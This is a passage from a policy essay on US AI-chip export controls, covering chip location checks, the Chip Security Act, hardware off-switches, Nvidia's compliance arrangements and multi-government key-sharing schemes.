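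Beijing can also cite the plans of one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, who told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act covers tracking, and Infobae reports that Foster will propose next year that every advanced processor verify its licence before going online. Congress would have to vote on that separately. But the Senate version of the Chip Security Act, as introduced, would already have required two departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of diverted chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the bill.

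### Whether location checks add security holes

The center's main objection is that Nvidia sells the same chips to America's friends. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might use it to locate chips inside American military systems or power grids, or to disrupt those systems. Older chips would still have the flaw after the rules shifted to newer ones. The center also expects the mechanism to use extra power and processing, which would make American chips less attractive to buyers.

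CAIS Action Fund replies that a delay-based check needs only a software update. The software would run separately from the customer's work and be unable to slow or stop it. The company would hold the data and alert the government only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Facilities with no internet connection could use on-site audits instead.

The reply largely answers the fear of remote shutdown, because a program that only signs messages can't change the chip's speed. It is weaker on intrusion, because any program that accepts outside messages can contain bugs, and the Salt Typhoon hackers found American wiretap systems useful whether or not they got in through them. The government could limit the damage by using auditors instead of the program at its own most sensitive sites.

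A harder problem is that supporters of location checks want two incompatible things. CAIS Action Fund defends the software as transparent and under the owner's control, much as Nvidia defends its own tools. TRT World reports that Nvidia first developed its location feature as an optional update for customers to install. But Barnett wants checks that owners cannot disable, on chips that work only if they prove their location. Such a chip has an off-switch, even if the law doesn't call it one. If someone blocked its connection to the landmark servers, an honest owner's data centre could stop. Only the weaker, voluntary check can plausibly be called harmless, but a smuggler can choose not to install it.

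### Which companies gain

Complying with a rule costs a large company little more than it costs a small one. A hypothetical monitoring programme that costs $5 million a year would take 10 percent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $50 million, 1 percent if it is $500 million and 0.025 percent if it is $20 billion.

The EU's data-protection law, GDPR, is a useful precedent. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that a week after enforcement began in 2018, websites were using 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, such as Google, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year but lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

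American rules on chips favour large firms more directly. Nvidia's tracking requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, which compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The November rule on remote access also exempts many American buyers from its licence requirement. These choices make sense for catching smugglers, but they also make business easier for big American cloud providers.

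Barnett goes further and recommends limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers and steering those buyers towards cloud access, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres that governments can track. Epoch AI estimates that five companies already owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that small or unidentified owners had about 17 percent. If such a policy moved half of that 17 percent to the five companies, their share would rise to about 79 percent.

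This conflicts with another part of his argument. Barnett lists the growing influence of AI companies among the ways that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and expects the companies to lobby against restraint. Microsoft, Google and Amazon develop AI models as well as renting out chips. His advice would make them easier to inspect but harder for governments to refuse. It would also let them see how much computing their smaller competitors use. He rates company influence as reversible but doesn't discuss how his recommendation might add to it.

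Large companies have lobbied for and against chip controls, depending on their position in the supply chain. The Gain AI Act would have let American buyers claim advanced chips before manufacturers could sell them to China. It had support in both parties, but Nvidia opposed it, and negotiators removed it from the defence act at the end of 2025. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the White House backed Nvidia's campaign, and that the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, accuses the company of spending $5 million on that campaign. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft and Amazon, which would have moved ahead of Chinese customers, supported the bill.

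So incumbents don't always welcome rules, and a company's support for a control is poor evidence of whether the control is good. Lobbying power doesn't always last, either. A year later, Congress was close to passing three chip bills. Foster told MIT Technology Review that the scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed had increased his colleagues' support for tracking.

### Nvidia's oversight of its own customers

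Nvidia now has to police customers whose purchases it profits from. It inspects their sites and decides which customers must run its tracking software. According to Infobae, *The New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry into one customer, Megaspeed, moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. This timing does not establish that the contact caused the transfer.

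On 3 December Jensen Huang told senators he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). A standard that depends on what the seller believed gives the seller little reason to investigate. In October Nvidia had said that the diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. Epoch AI's median estimate, which includes undetected smuggling, implies that smuggled chips made up over a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025.

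Nvidia responded to the scandal by creating a chief compliance officer post. On 23 November it said the officer would report to a committee of the board. A week later it changed the reporting line to both CEO Jensen Huang and the board, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The chief security officer and a new head of national security will also report to Huang. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, called the compliance job "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive". Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, told Reuters that reporting to both is normal and that what matters is who can hire, fire and pay the officer. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond when Reuters asked why all three roles would report to Huang. Singh's *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers*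 notes one stronger feature, a board committee for national security and export controls.

Huang's position makes the officer's independence more important. He resigned on 12 November after reports of affairs, including one with a Megaspeed executive who, according to American officials, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for his return. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that the White House gave Huang guidance on his testimony to Congress, and that Huang said the White House had solicited a reported $25 million donation from Nvidia for Trump's ballroom. The government is supposed to check Nvidia when Nvidia fails to check its customers, but ties this close make it more likely that both checks fail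 together.

### Rules that turn out to be wrong

A rule can set a bad threshold, use a bad definition or give the keys to the wrong party. The Chip Security Act may already contain a bad definition. The House committee's text, which Rehman quotes, requires techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If engineers invented a better check six months later, Commerce might not be able to require it until the law's second stage, up to about four years after enactment.

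Mistakes in hardware may disappear faster than mistakes in law. Suppose every chip sold in one year carries a badly designed feature, and designers drop it the next year. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold annually, those chips make up 60 percent of the total at the end of the first year, 24 percent a year later and 10 percent a year after that. By contrast, a 1998 law kept American satellites on the munitions list for about sixteen years.

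Choosing the wrong key-holder may be the hardest mistake to undo. Farrell and Newman point out that a rival to an established hub has to offer a better service and also persuade many users to switch together. A fairer arrangement would face the same difficulty if every data centre, cloud contract and export licence relied on signatures from one office in Washington. Where the public key is fixed in the chip's circuitry, as in Petrie's off-switch, owners could not change the key-holder even if they all agreed.

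### Safeguards and what they cost

A suspicious buyer can search a published chip design for a hidden channel and compare sample chips with the design, which is more convincing than Nvidia's denial that such a channel exists. A weakness of open software is that anyone who can read and install it can usually remove it too.

A location check can protect privacy by revealing only that a chip is outside China. Nvidia's version measured delays to Nvidia's own servers. Having several independent operators run the servers would prevent one company from holding a map of the world's chips. But a check that reveals less is also less useful against Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia, so officials will be tempted to make it collect more.

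A law could restrict the infrastructure to a narrow purpose. A ban on any agency requiring an off-switch would be stronger than the Chip Security Act's clause on the subject, although a later Congress could repeal it. Regulators can also widen a law's reach without new legislation, as American regulators did in 2005 when they extended the 1994 wiretap law to broadband. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would let Congress block individual chip licences by joint resolution. Its sponsor, Brian Mast, compared it to the controls on arms sales, but a president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with one.

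Expiry dates force a review only if no other power can extend the rule. The Export Administration Act, then the basis of American export controls, expired in 2001. Presidents kept its regulations in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in 2018.

Independent auditors should examine the government as well as the company, for example by checking which chips officials looked up and why. This safeguard weakens the tool least because it leaves the mechanism in place. It works only if the auditors can publish their findings, and publication can stop without any change in the law, as happened with the American testing centre's reports on models.

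**Exemptions for small developers.** California exempts companies below $500 million in revenue from its heavier duties, which carries little risk because few of them train frontier models. An exemption for small chip buyers would be riskier. If it covered anyone with fewer than 1,000 H100s, about 43 shell companies could together collect the 43,000 chips in the earlier training example. It would be safer for the government to pay for the tracking software and landmark servers, which would remove much of the cost to small buyers without exempting anyone.

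**Keys shared between states.** Suppose that five governments hold keys to a licensing system and *k* of them must sign before anyone can use it. If each would approve an action with probability *p*, independently of the others, the action goes ahead with probability

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{5} \binom{5}{j} p^{j} (1-p)^{5-j}$$

The table assumes that each government would approve an abuse with probability 0.3 and a legitimate yearly renewal with probability 0.8. Both figures are invented.

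| Signatures needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a renewal passes | Chance that the system survives five renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 47% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | 16% | 94% | 74% |
| 4 | 3% | 74% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 33% | 0.4% |

Requiring four signatures instead of three cuts the chance of abuse to about a fifth, but leaves the system only a 22 percent chance of lasting five years. In practice, governments do not act independently. If three of the five were close allies that always voted together, a three-signature rule would protect the other two no better than a single key. If two rivals such as Washington and Beijing both had to sign, either could end the arrangement by refusing.

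Designers also have to decide what happens when a renewal fails. If the chips keep running, the control ends. If they stop, as in Petrie's design, a minority large enough to block renewal can threaten to do so. Under a four-signature rule, any two governments could shut down every data centre that used the system by refusing to sign.

This trade-off is easier to accept for some tools than for others. Abuse of a register or a location check tells a government where a company's chips are, which is a real but limited harm. Governments can reasonably make these tools hard to remove and rely on auditors to catch misuse. Abuse of an off-switch can shut down another country's hospitals and banks, so an off-switch needs several keys and an early expiry date, even though both make it likely to lapse before anyone needs it.
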